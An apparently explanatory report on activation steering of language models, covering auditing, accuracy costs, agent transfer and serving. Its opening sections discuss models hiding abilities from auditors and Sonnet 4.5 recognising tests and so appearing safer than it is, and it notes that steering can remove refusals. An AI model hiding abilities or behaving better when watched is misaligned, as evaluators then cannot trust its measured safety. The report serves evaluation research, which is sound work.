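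How much a failed test should reassure an auditor depends on how often the test succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding an ability, and that the test never gives a false alarm. If steering reveals 85% of hidden abilities, a failed test lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.15) / (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90) ≈ 1.6%

If it reveals only 30% of them, the chance is still about 7%. Tan and colleagues measured the 85% success rate on skills they had hidden themselves, and the rate could be much lower for abilities hidden in other ways. An auditor with enough access could hide a harmless skill in a copy of the model under test and check whether the same procedure finds it.

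Testing too few scenarios can also miss rare misaligned actions. If a steered model takes no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That rate would be a serious problem for a model that handles millions of requests. The 3% figure applies only to scenarios of the same kind, under the same steering.

The opposite mistake is to assume that users could bring out any behaviour that steering brings out. Mishra and colleagues warn against this because no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly. Removing a model's refusals by steering shows what someone who can modify its internals could do. For an open-weight model, that includes anyone who downloads it. For a closed model, it includes the provider's staff and anyone who steals the weights, but not necessarily a customer who can only send prompts.

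A failure produced by steering can still matter for a closed model, because a prompt that the auditor hasn't tried might have much the same effect. Che and colleagues have argued that the prompts an auditor happens to try give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Mishra and colleagues recommend that evaluations keep evidence from steering separate from evidence from prompts. An auditor who finds a failure by steering can search for ordinary prompts that cause it, and report it as a risk from customers only if the search succeeds.

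The experiments on test recognition involve a different inference, because they concern how a model behaves with users who aren't trying to cause harm. The steered rate of 8% or 9% in Sonnet 4.5 is evidence that the test scenarios made the model look safer than it was. It is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because real users don't subtract vectors and real situations seldom resemble the invented temptations. Anthropic expects recognition to matter less in more realistic tests, and evaluators can check this by steering the model on each new set of scenarios and seeing whether its behaviour still changes.

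## What does steering cost someone who deploys an open model?

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can steer it freely, and with suitable software, steering adds little computation. The larger drawbacks are lost accuracy and the testing needed to keep that loss small.

### Behaviour against ability

Raising steering strength usually strengthens the behaviour up to a point and then damages the text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that moderate strengths gave the best balance between expressing a concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. A team therefore has to decide how much of the model's ability it will give up, then look for the largest effect within that limit.

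*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested this procedure in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. For each vector, Raj picked the layer with the largest effect on behaviour and tried strengths from −2 to 2. Raj kept the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores by more than a fixed number of percentage points on any of three benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, school science and common sense. Steering towards and away from each behaviour in each model gave 56 cases, and Raj checked every chosen strength on new questions.

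| Accuracy loss allowed | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit. This is partly because the test had too few questions. Raj required the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, not just the average, to stay within the limit. If steering changes the result on 4% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses, the bottom of that interval is about 1 point below zero. A team needs a much larger test to be confident that the loss is within 1 point.

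The 3-point limit covered only the three benchmarks. At the steering strengths chosen to meet it, accuracy on a separate test of school maths problems fell by an average of 10 points. That test had only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

The vectors also worked less well in free text than on multiple-choice questions. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering moved sycophancy from 2.29 down to 1.35 or up to 2.77, as intended. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, and steering hallucination in either direction raised the hallucination score. A team should therefore test the abilities its users depend on, in the format those users work in.

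In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and found none that beat prompting without more damage. They also measured how damage grows with steering strength, including for Heyman and Vandeputte's trained steering method in Gemma-2-2B. Compared with strength 0, strength 2, the best setting overall, raises that method's concept score by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average damage across eleven measures is about 11% of their range.

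The next table compares methods in the same model on a smaller set of concepts, with each method at its best overall strength. All scores run from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Improvement kept in other languages |
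|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Trained steering, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The difference of means is the cheapest vector to build but did badly here, losing nearly as much relevance and fluency as it gained in concept. (Yang and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods.)

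The largest published losses come from Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that turned a request such as "be funny" into adjustments to several features and chose the strength of each automatically. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested it in February 2026 for *Mind the Performance Gap*. They asked two Llama models 171 academic questions, requesting answers in each of 14 styles, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the replies.

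| Model and method | Behaviour, out of 5 | Coherence, out of 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no style requested | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no style requested | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

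The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the style. With Auto Steer, the 8B model's accuracy was 60.8% in a concise style but 32.2% in a humorous one. Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so some of the loss reflects garbled formatting rather than worse reasoning. Auto Steer also produced only one setting per style, and a weaker setting might have balanced style and accuracy better.

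### Does the usable range shrink in larger models?

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering may soon fail on more capable models. If steering is too weak, the model recovers and answers normally, as researchers have already seen in Llama 3.3 70B. If it is too strong, the text becomes incoherent. More capable models should be better at recovering, so the minimum useful strength might rise until it meets the strength that makes the text incoherent, and then no strength would work.

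One experiment tried this on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. The steered models then had to say what kind of bird a caracara is and solve five simple Python problems. The smaller models answered "owl" at strengths that left much of their coding ability intact, while the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Questions about geography and planets showed a similar trend in the three smallest models.

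This experiment is very small, with each vector taken from a single pair of words, which makes it noisy, and ability measured crudely on five coding problems. The author suspects that a well-known fact is unusually hard to override, perhaps because larger models store facts more redundantly. A vaguer belief, such as whether the model is being tested, might be easier to change. Readers objected that the post tested only the simplest kind of steering, and one reported no clear decline with size in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion weights, using a method that acts through the weights.

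Other evidence on how model size affects steering is mixed. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect in larger Llama 2 models. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that in the Pythia family, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the model with 160 million weights to 9 of 23 in the one with 6.9 billion, with little change above 2.8 billion. Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 12 points in Llama 70B and 18 points in Llama 8B, for similar gains in behaviour. Arditi and colleagues' refusal directions also worked in chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

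A general decline with size therefore looks unlikely so far, though it could still happen for vectors that push a model towards a false belief, such as those needed to suppress its recognition of tests.

### From chat to agent work and from examples to real tasks

Teams often tune a vector on short chats and then use it in an agent, which works through a task in several steps and calls tools. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* measured how the strength a refusal vector needs differs between the two settings. For each model, it tested many strengths in both settings and estimated the strength that produced half the full effect in each.

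| Model and aim | Chat | Agent | Agent strength as a share of chat strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

The vectors still worked in agents, and the estimated maximum effect was nearly the same in both settings. But a strength tuned in chat could be almost three times too high for a Qwen agent and slightly too low for a Llama one. (The increase in Llama is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically clear in a stricter analysis.)

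In Llama, the vector's effect in the agent was 7% of its effect in chat at one strength and 111% at another. If both settings were tested at only one strength, the same vector could therefore seem either to fail or to improve in the agent.

Some vectors need less adjustment. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that a direction controlling whether a model calls a tool still worked on new tasks and interfaces. Some of its tests kept the steering strength fixed, while others recalibrated it on examples from the new domain.

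Ordinary writing tasks can also weaken a vector's effect. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles in a Qwen and a Llama model. They tuned each vector on short questions, such as how to get better at public speaking, then used it while the models summarised documents or wrote emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries, but the style of a tweet became stronger. The short questions and the writing tasks used different scoring systems, which may account for some of the change.

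### Several vectors at once

A company that wants formal, brief and less sycophantic replies could add a vector for each trait. Subbiah and colleagues compared five ways of combining two vectors, and every one lowered the average style score by at least 15 points out of 100. In Llama, removing the overlap between the vectors and then adding them gave a style score of 56.5 and a coherence score of 56.0. Scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them gave 49.2 for style but 87.6 for coherence. With four vectors on the real writing tasks, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles.

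Geometry explains much of this trade-off. Four vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another have a sum of length 2. Damage grows roughly with the square of the strength, so the sum does about four times as much damage as one vector. Their average has length 0.5 and does about a quarter of the damage, but it applies each style at only a quarter of its original strength. Coherence did rise in the experiment as Subbiah and colleagues averaged more vectors.

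Steering towards one behaviour with a real vector also affects other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open models and found widespread side effects, which were often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The angle between two vectors is only a rough guide to these effects (the correlation was 0.29 in Raj's models), so a team has to test the combination it plans to use.

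### Serving steered requests

Many teams run open models with vLLM, a free program that processes tokens from many users' requests together. Plug-ins let it steer only some of those requests. *vLLM-Lens*, for instance, looks up which tokens in the batch belong to which request and adds the vector only where a request specifies it. IBM's plug-in, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), reads the vector, layers and strength from a configuration file, and each request can override those settings.

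Adding a steering vector takes almost no time, but inserting it badly can slow the whole model. To save time, vLLM records the sequence of operations on the graphics processor and replays it for each new token. Research tools such as NNsight and TransformerLens interrupt this sequence with ordinary Python code, so the main processor has to launch every operation separately.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) instead builds the steering into the recorded sequence. Steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the time between tokens by 1.2% with this system, 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. A reply that normally takes 10 seconds would take about 10.1, 25 and 54 seconds, respectively.

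Other software built on vLLM is similarly fast for simple steering. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds 11 to 22 times those of earlier steering tools. Blum and colleagues found that its overhead was comparable to that of their own tool for a single fixed vector, but that more complex interventions cut its output by up to 39%. In a demonstration of IBM's plug-in in *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), a small model took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering, compared with 25.1 seconds when steered with the widely used Hugging Face library.

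Saving activations slows a model down more than adding a vector does. *vLLM-Lens* ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it recorded one layer's activations for every token. Prompt caching is also still a problem, because Blum and colleagues' system cannot yet steer requests differently when they share a cached opening.

### Upkeep

A steering vector needs retesting whenever the model changes. It may still work after fine-tuning, though often with a different effect. A new generation of models needs a new vector and usually a new search for the best layer and strength. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and dimensions, yet Raj found that sycophancy vectors worked best at layer 12 in the older model and layer 16 in the newer one.

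Rebuilding the vector may take only minutes. Testing takes longer, since Raj's procedure involved running about 4,400 benchmark questions at each of nine steering strengths, or nearly 40,000 per behaviour, before any checks of free text. A team that keeps its example texts, test questions and control directions can rerun most of this automatically.

Changes to the serving software can also cause errors. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a monitoring tool for vLLM, explains that vLLM performs a Llama layer's final addition to the residual stream in the next layer. A tool that reads the layer's most obvious output therefore gets only the result of the feed-forward step. A team could build a steering vector from that result without seeing an error message. *Undercurrent* guards against such mistakes by accepting only a vLLM version that its developers have tested.

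A safety vector affects only the copies of a model that apply it. If a developer publishes a model with a vector that makes it refuse dangerous requests, anyone who downloads the weights can leave the vector out. Editing the weights would make the behaviour the default, but a user could still reverse it with further training. A team that runs the model on its own servers can apply the vector to every request, as long as it also stops customers from overriding the steering settings.

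### Choosing a method for one task

Suppose a team runs Llama 3.1 8B as a maths tutor, and the model too often agrees with students' mistakes. Steering is a plausible remedy, because Raj found that sycophancy was the behaviour that responded best to it in free text. But steering could also make the tutor worse at maths, since maths ability fell at strengths that were acceptable on the other benchmarks.

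The team writes an instruction to correct mistakes politely, builds a steering vector, and trains a LoRA on examples of good corrections. It tests all three on its own tutoring questions, with the following invented results:

| Method | Agrees with a mistaken student | Extra errors on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 0% |
| Prompting | 20% | 0% |
| Steering | 12% | 4% |
| LoRA | 10% | 1% |

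If 200 of every 1,000 messages contain a mistake, the tutor's failures per 1,000 messages are

200 × (rate of agreeing) + 800 × (rate of extra errors)

This gives 80 failures with no change, 40 with prompting, 56 with steering and 28 with the LoRA. Of the methods that don't train the weights, steering corrects the most mistakes, but its extra errors on the other 800 messages outweigh that advantage. It would produce fewer failures than prompting only if more than a third of messages contained a mistake.

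The team should start with the prompt, which takes almost no work and carries over easily to the next model. If 40 failures per 1,000 messages is still too many, the LoRA is worth the work of collecting training examples and retraining it for each new model. Steering would make more sense if the team wanted to adjust the tutor's firmness for each student, for example by making it stricter during exam practice. The team would then need to measure the extra maths errors at every steering strength it offered.
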